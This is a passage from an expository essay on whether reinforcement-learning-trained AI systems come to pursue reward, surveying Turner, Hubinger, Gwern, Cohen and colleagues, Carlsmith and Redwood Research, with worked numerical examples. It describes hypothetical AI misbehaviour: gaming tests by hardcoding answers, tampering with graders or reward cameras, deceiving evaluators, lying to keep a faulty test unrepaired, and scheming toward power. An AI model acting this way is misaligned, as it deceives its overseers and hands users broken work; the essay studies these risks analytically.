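He also thinks this approach gives the AI a reason to deceive whoever evaluates its plans. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they score each plan by how many diamonds an expert expects it to yield. If inner alignment succeeds perfectly, the AI will pursue high estimates from the expert, so it will benefit from any plan that makes the expert overestimate the yield. The developers then need an expert whom even a very capable AI can't fool. An AI that valued diamonds themselves would have no such reason to deceive the expert.

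Hubinger has largely conceded the point about the plan. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" in formulating the terms was to take this plan for granted as the way to make AI safe. According to Turner, Hubinger's later version is less demanding. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, the aim is a network that cares about gold coins, and it doesn't matter that a fake video could fool the person giving the reward. Hubinger still expects that developers would need enough varied rewards to rule out similar goals, such as collecting silver coins. Turner accepts that rewarding wins works well in chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

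Turner therefore objects to a way of building AI. His objection doesn't show that a network's goal will match its training objective, and his own approach relies on the two being different. A dog that cared only about treats would stop standing on its hind legs once it no longer expected one, so the trainer needs the treats to instil something other than a desire for treats.

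## The view that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal

Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that a network trained on a reward may not pursue that reward. Hubinger and colleagues still treat the reward as an objective, which the network may or may not adopt. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues instead that a reward is a signal that changes the network, and that it is usually a mistake to read it as a statement of what the network should want.

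He is arguing against the expectation that training produces reward optimizers. In his everyday example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. In a later essay on TurnTrout, his website, he separated three claims that the original had run together:

1. Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained system's target.
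2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimize the reward signal.

The claim about definitions could be true even if the prediction about trained systems were false. If every trained system turned out to pursue reward, that would be an empirical finding about training that nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "reinforcement learning".

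### Reward as a multiplier

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. "Model-free" means that the algorithm learns which actions to favour without learning to predict what each action leads to. The simplest of these methods is REINFORCE. After the policy tries an action, REINFORCE changes the parameters by this amount:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ denotes the parameters, α the step size, R the reward, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The reward multiplies the gradient, so a reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

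Suppose a policy chooses among actions A, B and C. It has one adjustable score for each action, and it turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. All three scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3. The policy tries A and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the gradient update adds 1 minus A's probability to A's score, and subtracts from each other score that action's probability. A's score rises to 2/3 and the other two fall to −1/3. The probabilities become about 0.58 for A and 0.21 each for B and C.

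The new policy consists of those three scores. They would be the same if the reward had been 0.5 and the step size 2, so they can't contain a record of the reward itself. Most practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average for similar attempts, so that a below-average result makes an action less likely. PPO, which developers have often used to train language models on human feedback, also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. In these methods too, the reward affects the policy by setting the size and direction of an update.

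### From stronger actions to motives

The formula shows how reward changes what a policy does. To predict what the policy comes to aim for, Turner also asks which computations led to the rewarded action.

He imagines someone going out for pizza after work. Along the way she thinks that the shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see her friends, and that a slice in front of her is hers to eat. The taste triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. She becomes more likely to go for pizza in similar situations, but none of the strengthened thoughts was about reward. If she had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and after enough repetitions she might come to care about reward for its own sake.

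Suppose a person trains an agent to put trash in a can by pressing a button to reward it whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Even if the agent later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button itself, because its training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed.

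Turner adds that most goals give an agent a reason to stay away from the button. If an agent that wants trash put away can predict that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, it can also predict that less trash would get put away. He thinks this is why most people don't seek out drugs that would take over their motivation. However, Pope points out that such an agent might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the agent's goals. The agent would then be seeking power without seeking reward, which is close to Russell's worry about the off switch.

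The human evidence is less favourable to Turner than his pizza story suggests. He concedes in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, those people would be reward optimizers by his definition. He doesn't think pleasure is the same as the signal the brain learns from, though he says he doesn't know how the two are related. He also expects intelligent agents to have some secondary interest in reward, and predicts only that it won't be their main motive.

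### What the policy never tries

In the example with three actions, suppose B would have earned nothing and C would have earned 10. After the policy tried A, the update made C less likely, even though C was the best action by far. The policy's expected reward fell from 3.67 to 2.70 because the update could only use the reward for the action the policy tried.

This matters because seizing the reward button may be like C. It might yield more reward than any other action, but an agent that never tries it gets no update toward it. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a real agent. Turner says that if those conditions held for people, a large enough reward would eventually lead anyone to travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine.

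However, averaging over the actions that the policy could have tried gives a different result:

| Action tried | Reward | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 10 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | more than 0.99 |
| Average of the three updates | | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The average update is the exact gradient of expected reward, and following it raises the policy's expected reward from 3.67 to about 9.26. Policy-gradient methods therefore increase reward on average, and this part of Turner's argument holds only where exploration is limited. With three actions, exploration isn't limited for long, since C still has a 21% chance of being chosen on the next try. But a language model's response can be thousands of tokens long. If a particular way of taking over the grader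 has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Even the exact gradient would barely raise its probability, because an action's contribution to the gradient is proportional to how likely the action already is.

A network can also become more likely to do something it has never tried, because all its actions share the same parameters. An agent that earns rewards by editing one kind of file may become more likely to edit other kinds. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on the essay, mentions this exception and adds that much of the point of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough.

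Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, doubts that limited exploration can leave an agent pursuing the task instead of the reward, as Turner's argument requires. He thinks this could happen only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Real graders make mistakes all the time, so an agent can learn that reward and the task differ without stumbling on a reward button. If the people comparing a chatbot's answers slightly prefer confident ones, an ordinary training run includes many cases where a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant right one. Steve Byrnes, who studies how brains and AI systems learn from reward, replies that the early stages may matter most. If reward and task completion go together in an agent's first experiences, it could come to want either or both. An agent that came to want to complete the task could then avoid experiences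 that would change that goal.

Another dispute is whether a network must try out a thought before training can reinforce it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, imagines an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about this number and wonders whether to try to increase it. He suggests that even if the agent decides not to, training could still adjust it slightly toward deciding that it should. Pope objects that the training algorithm can't push toward an answer the agent never gives. Matthew Gray disagrees, because some parameters may already govern how much the network's estimate of reward affects its actions.

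The formula partly supports both of them. If a network already contains an estimate of reward, and that estimate favoured the action that earned the reward, the gradient will give the estimate more influence, because this makes the action more likely. The agent doesn't have to try out a new motive first. If the network contains no such estimate, the gradient has nothing to strengthen. Turner therefore replies that Wei Dai's story assumes most of what it is supposed to show.

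### Whether a reward function represents a goal

Economists and AI researchers usually use "goal" to mean something that ranks outcomes. Turner argues that a reward function instead provides a schedule of updates. In the example with three actions, suppose we subtract 2 from every reward. A now earns −1 instead of 1, but it is still one point better than B and nine points worse than C, so the ranking of outcomes is the same. The update when the policy tries A does change, and now lowers A's probability to about 0.16 instead of raising it to 0.58. However, the average of the three possible updates stays the same, so the objection applies to the individual updates a network receives and not to the overall direction of training.

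Developers sometimes reward an agent for intermediate steps, such as moving closer to an object, much as the dog trainer rewarded lifted paws. They use this technique, called reward shaping, because the agent would learn too slowly if they rewarded only the final result.

Turner makes a similar complaint about the word "loss" in another essay on TurnTrout. He finds that people use it for four things:

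- the computation that a machine carries out during training
- the mathematical function that this computation implements, about which researchers can prove theorems
- a function that is supposed to express a human goal
- something that an agent cares about keeping low

He would keep the word for the computation and the mathematical function. He would stop describing a loss function as "aligned with" a goal such as writing good novels, because it isn't clear what this predicts. It might mean that only a good novel can achieve a low loss, or that training on the loss produces a model that writes good novels when asked. He also wants anyone who says an agent cares about its loss to specify what it cares about. A network that predicts text might care about the number stored in the computer's memory, in which case it would gain by overwriting the number with zero. It might instead care about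 its predictions matching the text, which overwriting the number would not help with.

Hubinger replied to the 2022 essay that reward functions are often structured as objectives. If developers had AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans for the highest total reward, they could give it a reward function and get a reward maximizer. Turner accepts this about AIXI but thinks no practical training method produces anything like it. Their disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Hubinger also denies that developers know how to make a trained network pursue a specified reward.

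### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who commented on the essay, thinks its title adds to the confusion by implying that there is only one optimization target. He prefers to ask separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the policy optimizes, and he avoids asking about "the agent" because the word can refer to either. He compares Turner's complaint to telling biologists that evolution doesn't optimize for genetic fitness because people don't pursue it.

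This objection applies to the claim about definitions. Reward is by definition the target of the algorithm, at least in methods built to raise expected reward, but it is not by definition the target of the policy, which is the claim Turner needs. Daniel Filan made a related point about sentences from two review articles that Turner had quoted as mistakes. One describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement, which is correct if "the agent" includes the algorithm that finds the policy. Turner had also cited *Reward is enough* as a clear example of the error, but after Ngo's challenge he said he had misread part of it and provisionally withdrew the criticism.

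Turner still thinks the confusion is widespread, and reports that a senior researcher made the mistake when predicting the result of a specific training run. He also describes a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. One commenter suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy that maximizes reward. Turner replied that Bengio was clearly talking about how trained policies would behave in new situations. If Turner is right, he and Bengio disagreed about how trained policies behave, and not only about the word "agent".

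### Systems that plan

A more damaging objection comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents and leaves out planners, people and today's language models.

Planners, which search for the actions with the highest total reward, are the clearest exception. If designers write a reward function into a planner, that function represents the program's goal, and the program optimizes it. Turner's claim about goals and his prediction both fail here, but his claim about definitions still holds because the outcome depends on how the designers built the program. Turner and Gwern disagree about mixed systems such as AlphaZero, which combines search with a learned network. Gwern points out that with enough search, actual wins and losses correct the network's mistaken estimates. Turner replies that in practice the system relies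 mostly on the learned estimates, and he suspects that the important factor is how much of a system's computation is search.

Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce a policy that optimizes reward anyway. He describes a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward at a time. If we train a simple network without memory while the left lever gives the reward, it learns to pull left. If we then freeze its weights and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left and gets no reward, as Turner would expect. But suppose we train a network with memory, show it the rewards it has received, and swap the levers many times during training. With its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then switch to the other.

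For example, suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the levers have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull. After a long run of mostly successful pulls, the chance that the levers have swapped is only about 9% after one failure, but about 50% after two in a row and 90% after three. A network that has learned to approximate this calculation will change levers after two or three failures. The training algorithm only multiplied updates by rewards, but the policy it produced tracks where the reward is and pursues it.

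The example shows that policy-gradient training can produce reward-directed behaviour, but not that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because collecting the reward is the whole task and the task and the reward never conflict. The behaviour also depended on the network receiving its rewards as an input and on training that kept changing which lever gave the reward. A coding agent that can see test results as it works is in a somewhat similar position, but one that only receives a score after it has finished is not.

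Excluding people from the argument is awkward for Turner, because much of his evidence is about them. If the argument applies only to model-free methods, it leaves out people, who plan, and his examples of diners who don't chase reward and adults who avoid drugs give it little support. If it also applies to planners, he has to explain why an agent that can predict its rewards wouldn't choose by them. Byrnes would frame the argument around a class of planning agents that includes people, and would soften "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". Christiano doubts that the human case shows much either way, since human brains do a good deal besides learning from reward.

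Developers do train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the formula applies to them. Gwern argues that the models learn to plan before this training begins, by learning to predict text that human planners wrote. This challenges only Turner's prediction, and not decisively, because a model that plans could plan toward something other than reward. But Gwern adds that these models do optimize reward, and he cites their reward hacking as the result.

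### Reward hacking and the argument Turner withdrew

In his later essay, Turner replies to people who think that reward hacking refuted his 2022 essay. He traces the confusion to a 2016 definition of "reward hacking" that covered two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to do well on a task. For example, a coding agent might hardcode the expected test answers instead of writing a working program. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner says that nearly all the reward hacking people have observed in language models is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay wasn't about.

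He also says that researchers have no good test for some kinds of reward optimization. An agent could choose its actions because they maximize reward without tampering with the mechanism that computes it. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be aiming at reward, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. This uncertainty also weakens Turner's argument, because if the same behaviour can come from different motives, the examples of specification gaming can't show that the models don't care about reward.

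Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In his 2022 essay, he reasoned that for reward to become a system's main goal, training would probably have to strengthen thoughts about reward early on, before other goals had formed, and that at this stage the system wouldn't know what reward was. He wrote that asking why an early agent wouldn't put trash away for the sake of reward was like asking why an agent working in a blue room wouldn't do it for the sake of the blue walls. In a 2025 correction to the TurnTrout copy of the essay, he notes that language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore have thoughts about reward early on, and training from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". Turner says he had been imagining robots and hadn't understood how pretraining changed the starting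 point.

This greatly weakens his reply to Wei Dai. A gradient can strengthen a concern with reward only if the network already has some basis for one, and pretraining provides it. Pretraining also provides a basis for many other motives, including wanting to be helpful or to write good code, so the correction implies that reward optimization is possible but not that we should expect it.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of the head start from pretraining. He also thinks models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may act out this stereotype once they regard themselves as smart AIs. Finally, he now thinks it is easier than he expected to give a language model a chosen priority, so someone could instruct or train a model to pursue reward.

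He nevertheless predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has set out two questions that could prove him wrong. The answer to the main one is yes if someone publishes a credible result about a trained system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
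- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Unintended solutions to the task don't count.

The other question is whether reinforcement learning itself caused the behaviour. The answer is yes only if the main result holds up and researchers also rule out the influence of text about AI. They could do this by repeating the result with a model that had never read about reinforcement learning or misbehaving AI, by removing the stereotype of AI from a model and finding that the behaviour remained, or by showing through analysis that reinforcement learning alone had produced it.

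Turner says the evidence so far supports him, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a model hardly ever altered its own reward function. But his conditions leave out a lot of behaviour that developers would want to prevent. A coding agent that hardcoded test answers on every task would not count against him, even though its users would get broken software. Some cases are also hard to classify. An agent asked to make a program faster might change the clock that measures the running time. This would be tampering with the grader if the clock is part of the reward function, but an unintended solution if the clock is one of the function's inputs.

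## The view that training favours systems that pursue reward

Some researchers accept that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal but expect capable systems to pursue it anyway. They argue that systems that pursue reward will often earn more of it, so training will tend to produce them.

### Agents that test where their reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a detailed argument of this kind in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explains the paper's central thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. Developers want an agent to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits, and give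 the agent the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

As long as the camera faces the box, everything the agent observes fits two hypotheses. The reward might depend on the number on the box, or on the number in front of the camera. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that if people can think of these possibilities, we should expect a very advanced agent to notice them too. The agent could then test them by holding paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

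Suppose the box would keep showing 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and the test takes one step in which the agent earns nothing. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead expects a total of 600 if it leaves the camera alone. If it runs the test, it has a 10% chance of earning 1 on each of the other 999 steps and a 90% chance of earning 0.6, for an expected total of about 639. The test is worth running even though it will probably fail. For an agent that plans only 10 steps ahead, the test lowers the expected total from 6 to 5.76.

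In this setup the camera hypothesis is true, so the test succeeds. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. In a popular article that The Decoder reprinted, the three researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The problem comes from the physical equipment that carries the number to the agent. Russell's usual explanation, that people left something out of the objective, doesn't apply, because the number on the box is exactly what they want to raise.

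The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It does not start with a large bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
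4. Testing the hypotheses is possible and costs little.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to run the test, and the last two imply that people could not stop the agent from taking control of its reward.

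### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Cohen's argument assumes an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing the ones that lead to the most reward. A trained language model may not work this way, since policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee it. Cohen also says that keeping an agent close to a policy that imitates people, as the penalty in human-feedback training does, could prevent the experimentation his argument requires. He expects such penalties to become much less useful once reinforcement learning produces generally superhuman abilities.

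The assumption that an agent loses little by running a test can also fail. An agent with a short planning horizon has little to gain from a test, and an agent that has stopped learning can't use the result. Freezing a language model's weights doesn't fully stop it from learning, because a frozen network that receives its rewards as input can still adapt to them, as in Gwern's game with two levers. But a model that never receives its reward as input can't directly test a hypothesis about where the reward comes from.

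Language models may meet the assumption about bias more easily than older systems did. An agent that has only seen chess positions would probably favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a hypothesis about the computer that records the wins would have to specify much more. A language model has already been trained on text about computers, graders and reward. Cohen expects many advanced agents to be built on pretrained models of the world, so they wouldn't have to learn this from scratch.

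Cohen has also replied to Turner's argument. He accepts that a chess agent could earn superhuman reward just by trying to win. But he gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then pursue that. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere, and find that it works there too.

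The example shows that a very general agent needs to be able to work out what is being rewarded. It is less clear that the agent would want to control the equipment that records the reward. People who take up a new video game try to raise their score, but few edit the computer's memory to do it. Cohen objects to drawing conclusions from people, because many human drives are innate. For example, people feel attracted to others before any romantic contact has rewarded them. This objection weakens Turner's evidence from human life, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent will transfer its strategy from games to its own training.

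### Seeking reward within an episode

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a more limited kind of reward-seeker that pursues reward on the current episode for its own sake. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that training directly pushes the system to do well on. For a coding agent, this is usually one attempt at one task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so if developers reward an agent separately for reporting honestly on its work, the report is a separate episode even though it concerns the same task.

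Carlsmith compares AI systems to employees. One engineer wants to design the product the company asked for, another wants to design something slightly different that happens to please the company, and a third, who corresponds to the reward-seeker, wants a good performance review. An engineer who wants a good review only to gain power later corresponds to a schemer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a deceptively aligned system.

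Carlsmith accepts that training on reward does not determine a system's goals, but he thinks goals close to reward deserve special attention. They lead directly to highly rewarded behaviour, at least in a system that understands its situation. Developers can also detect and penalize many of the alternatives. For example, if an agent is motivated by curiosity, they can put it in situations where following its curiosity earns less reward, but they can't do this if pursuing the agent's goal always earns the most reward.

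The "reward" that a system pursues could be a sensor reading, a judge's opinion or a number in a database. These agree during ordinary training, so systems that pursue different ones would behave alike until they could change one without changing the others. Carlsmith considers it very uncertain how such systems would behave in new situations.

### Motives as products of selection

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, combined these possibilities in a single framework, the behavioral selection model. It deals with cognitive patterns, which are parts of a network's computation that influence its behaviour, such as a habit or a desire. If a pattern leads to rewarded behaviour, training tends to give it more influence. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore predict which patterns will guide a finished system by identifying the ones that cause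 the behaviour training selects.

For a coding agent, the chain of cause and effect runs roughly like this:

1. A pattern leads the agent to make an edit.
2. The edit makes the tests pass.
3. The grader gives a reward.
4. The training algorithm strengthens the pattern.
5. Developers deploy the agent, and the pattern influences its work for users.
6. That influence has further effects, possibly including more power for the agent.

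An agent could aim at any point in this chain. A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. A schemer wants something after that influence, so it pursues reward and deployment as means to that end. Other agents have a mixture of narrower motives for earlier points, such as writing clean code and matching whatever the tests expect. Mallen and Shlegeris call this mixture a kludge.

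Suppose we train agents of equal ability on 100 tasks. In 90 of them the tests are sound, and in the other 10 the tests are mistaken and pass only if the code gives a wrong answer. The agents would score as follows:

| What the agent wants | Sound tests passed | Mistaken tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Reward on this attempt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Power after deployment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
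| Correct code, except where a test expects something else | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Training on these tasks selects against the agent that only wants correct code, but the other three get the same score. They could still behave very differently in use. If they could edit the results file, the reward-seeker would have a reason to do so. The schemer would edit it only if that served its longer-term plans, and the agent with mixed motives might not want to edit it at all.

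Training can also favour better motives than reward-seeking if developers change the tasks or the instructions. They could repair the 10 mistaken tests, which would help the agent that wants correct code. They could also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed. A model that wants to follow instructions can then earn the full reward without becoming a reward-seeker.

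The model's predictions are weaker when training ends well below the best possible score. The coding agent described earlier, which succeeds on 70% of its tasks, may not have any of the motives that would lead to the highest score. Training may never have produced those motives, or may have been too slow to favour them over others that led to nearly as high a score.

### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

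In January 2026, Mallen argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take other fitness-seekers just as seriously. One kind cares about the return on each action, which is the total discounted reward that follows it:

return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a coding agent receives a single reward of 1 when it finishes, and γ is 1. Every action it took then has a return of 1, the same as the reward for the episode. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action will behave exactly like one that cares about the whole episode, so training won't favour one over the other. Mallen thinks the first agent might be less likely to take over, because it can't do much in a single action. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since its actions might still be coordinated.

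Another kind of fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, wants to be deployed regardless of its reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that would reveal the difference. Developers place an AI in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it controls its own training there, and watch what it does. If the AI cares only about reward on the current episode and believes them, it should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would leave the reward alone so that it could still be deployed.

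If developers keep retraining the systems that fail such tests, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, or with reward-seekers that have learned not to believe the tests. If they avoid training against the tests, they might keep detecting misaligned systems without getting one they can trust. Commercial competition would make it harder to keep rejecting those systems.

Reward-seekers may also care about more than one episode. Text about AI usually refers to a model by one name, as if its copies were one individual, so a reward-seeking model might want reward for every copy. Suppose a coding agent exploits a faulty test and is then asked, in a separately rewarded episode, how it passed. If it cares only about reward in the current episode, it would confess, because confessing gets the most reward. If it also cares about reward for future copies, it might lie so that developers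 don't repair the test, even though lying gets it less reward now. Training on such linked episodes would tend to remove the concern for other copies, unless the agent learned to hide it.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers which kind of reward-seeker developers are likely to get in the near future. It tentatively gives a 55% chance to one that cares only about the current episode, 25% to one that cares about later episodes and protects this goal during training, and 20% to one that cares about later episodes but doesn't protect the goal. These probabilities are conditional on the system being a reward-seeker, so they aren't estimates of how likely reward-seeking is.

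### Selection by researchers

Researchers also select for reward when they choose training algorithms, because they keep those that reliably produce high-scoring policies across many tasks. Turner's argument relies partly on agents failing to explore, but researchers have good reason to replace an algorithm that explores too little. Over time, this selection could produce policies that come closer to maximizing reward than those Turner had in mind.

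Turner's distinction between earning reward and aiming at it still applies, since researchers compare policies by how much reward they earned. Researchers also want methods that are cheap to run, and users complain when a coding agent exploits its tests instead of fixing the bug. Researchers therefore favour systems that do well on these measures combined, and those systems may or may not desire reward.

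This selection is also much coarser than gradient descent. Picking the best of 1,000 training methods provides only about 10 bits of selection, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. That could be enough to choose a method that explores well or adds a planner, but it's unlikely to be enough to pick out one precise motive unless the method already tends to produce it.

### Which motives are easiest to learn

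If several motives would score equally well, the number of possible solutions of each kind doesn't tell us which one a network will learn, as Belrose and Pope's example of addition showed. There are many more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, and there are also a great many possible mixtures of narrow motives. But we also need to know which motives training can easily reach from the network's starting point.

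Mallen gives two reasons to expect fitness-seeking that don't depend on counting. First, a goal that applies everywhere can be strengthened on every task, whereas a habit suited to one task is strengthened only there. Second, a schemer has to keep track of why it wants reward. If that extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, it may fade and leave an agent that simply wants the reward. Neither reason is decisive. An agent that follows the short rule "do what the grader rewards" still has to work out what each grader rewards and how to do the task.

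A toy model shows when the advantage of a general goal could matter. Suppose that in a share p of its attempts, a coding agent works out what the grader wants and aims at that. In the rest, it relies on skills specific to the task. At first p is 1%, and attempts of the first kind earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. A policy-gradient step of size 1 changes the log-odds of p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), by:

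p × (1 − p) × (difference in average reward)

This is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002, so training on one kind of task barely changes p. But suppose there are many kinds of task, and whatever the agent learns about aiming at the grader carries over fully from each kind to all the others. With 30 kinds, the change is 30 times as large. The task-specific skills don't carry over, so they improve at the same pace however many kinds there are. If they take 50 rounds to close the gap in reward at a steady rate, and we treat training as continuous, the results are:

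| Kinds of task | Share of attempts aimed at the grader after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 30 | 97% |

A concern with the grader can spread before the specific skills catch up only if there are enough kinds of task. More kinds are needed when the starting share is lower. If p began at 0.1% instead of 1%, the share would need about 200 kinds of task to reach one half, instead of about 22. Pretraining teaches a language model about graders and reward, so it could raise the starting share and reduce the variety of tasks needed.

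The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If aiming at the grader doesn't earn more reward at the start, training gives it no advantage. Skills such as arithmetic and debugging also carry over to many tasks without any thought about the grader. The two kinds of attempt overlap too, because an agent that wants the tests to pass usually still has to know how to fix the bug. As its debugging improves, both kinds of attempt will earn more reward.

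Researchers could test the argument by training small language models, varying how often each model reasons about the grader at the start of training and how similar its tasks are. The argument would be supported if reward-seeking spread as the tasks became more varied, and spread sooner in models that started with more of it. If general skills spread just as easily, more varied training might produce a more capable agent without making it more likely to seek reward.

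## The view that language models imitate rather than pursue goals

The arguments about reward apply to reinforcement learning, but a language model usually spends far more of its training on pretraining, where it learns to predict what people wrote and receives no reward for achieving outcomes. Some researchers conclude that such a model imitates and has no goals of its own, and that any apparent goals belong to the characters in the text it produces.

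### What the pretraining loss favours

The loss in pretraining is called cross-entropy. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, and people answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss is:

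−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

We can compare this with a reward of 1 each time the model says "yes":

| Probability of "yes" | Expected loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.99 |

Suppose 70% of the people in the data answer "yes" to a question and 30% answer "no". The loss is lowest when the model's probability of "yes", q, matches the data, because the slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.70. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% does badly because its loss is 4.61 whenever someone answers "no". The reward, by contrast, keeps rising as "yes" becomes more likely, so the policy that earns the most reward always says "yes".

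The same holds for any number of possible tokens, because the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = unpredictability of the text + distance of the model's probabilities from the text's

In the example, the unpredictability is 0.61, and training cannot reduce it. The distance, called the KL divergence, is zero only when the probabilities match.

This weakens Russell's premise about extreme values. If the training text recorded how people had divided water between farms and a river, a perfect imitator would send all the water to the farms only as often as those people did, and it would also copy their mistakes.

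Imitation can still require a lot of skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. A model has to be able to multiply to continue it reliably.

### Why pretraining gives no reason to steer

In pretraining, a model can't lower its loss by steering the text toward something easy to predict, because the next token comes from the training text whatever the model predicted.

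Suppose half of the documents that begin a certain way continue with a nursery rhyme the model has memorized, and the other half continue with ten random digits, each of which adds 2.3 to the loss. The model minimizes its expected loss by giving each continuation a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 at the point where they diverge. If it gives the rhyme 99% instead, its expected loss at that point rises to 2.31, and the digits still appear in half of the documents. Steering toward predictable text would lower the loss only if the model wrote the text itself and was scored on how predictable the result was. It could then choose the rhyme every time and avoid the loss of 23 from the digits.

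When someone uses the model, its own words become context for what it writes next, but pretraining never favoured a word for its effect on later text. This doesn't rule out a network that has acquired a goal and predicts well as a means to it, as in deceptive alignment. Such a goal would have to come from something other than the benefits of influencing what comes later in the text.

A model could also look ahead by giving up some accuracy on the present token to do better on later ones. Modern language models are transformers, networks that can use what they computed for earlier tokens. Since training lowers the total loss over a passage, a later token can influence what the network learns to compute at an earlier one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this kind of looking ahead pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, the breadcrumbs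 hypothesis, is that the network computes only what helps with the present token, and that this happens to help later as well.

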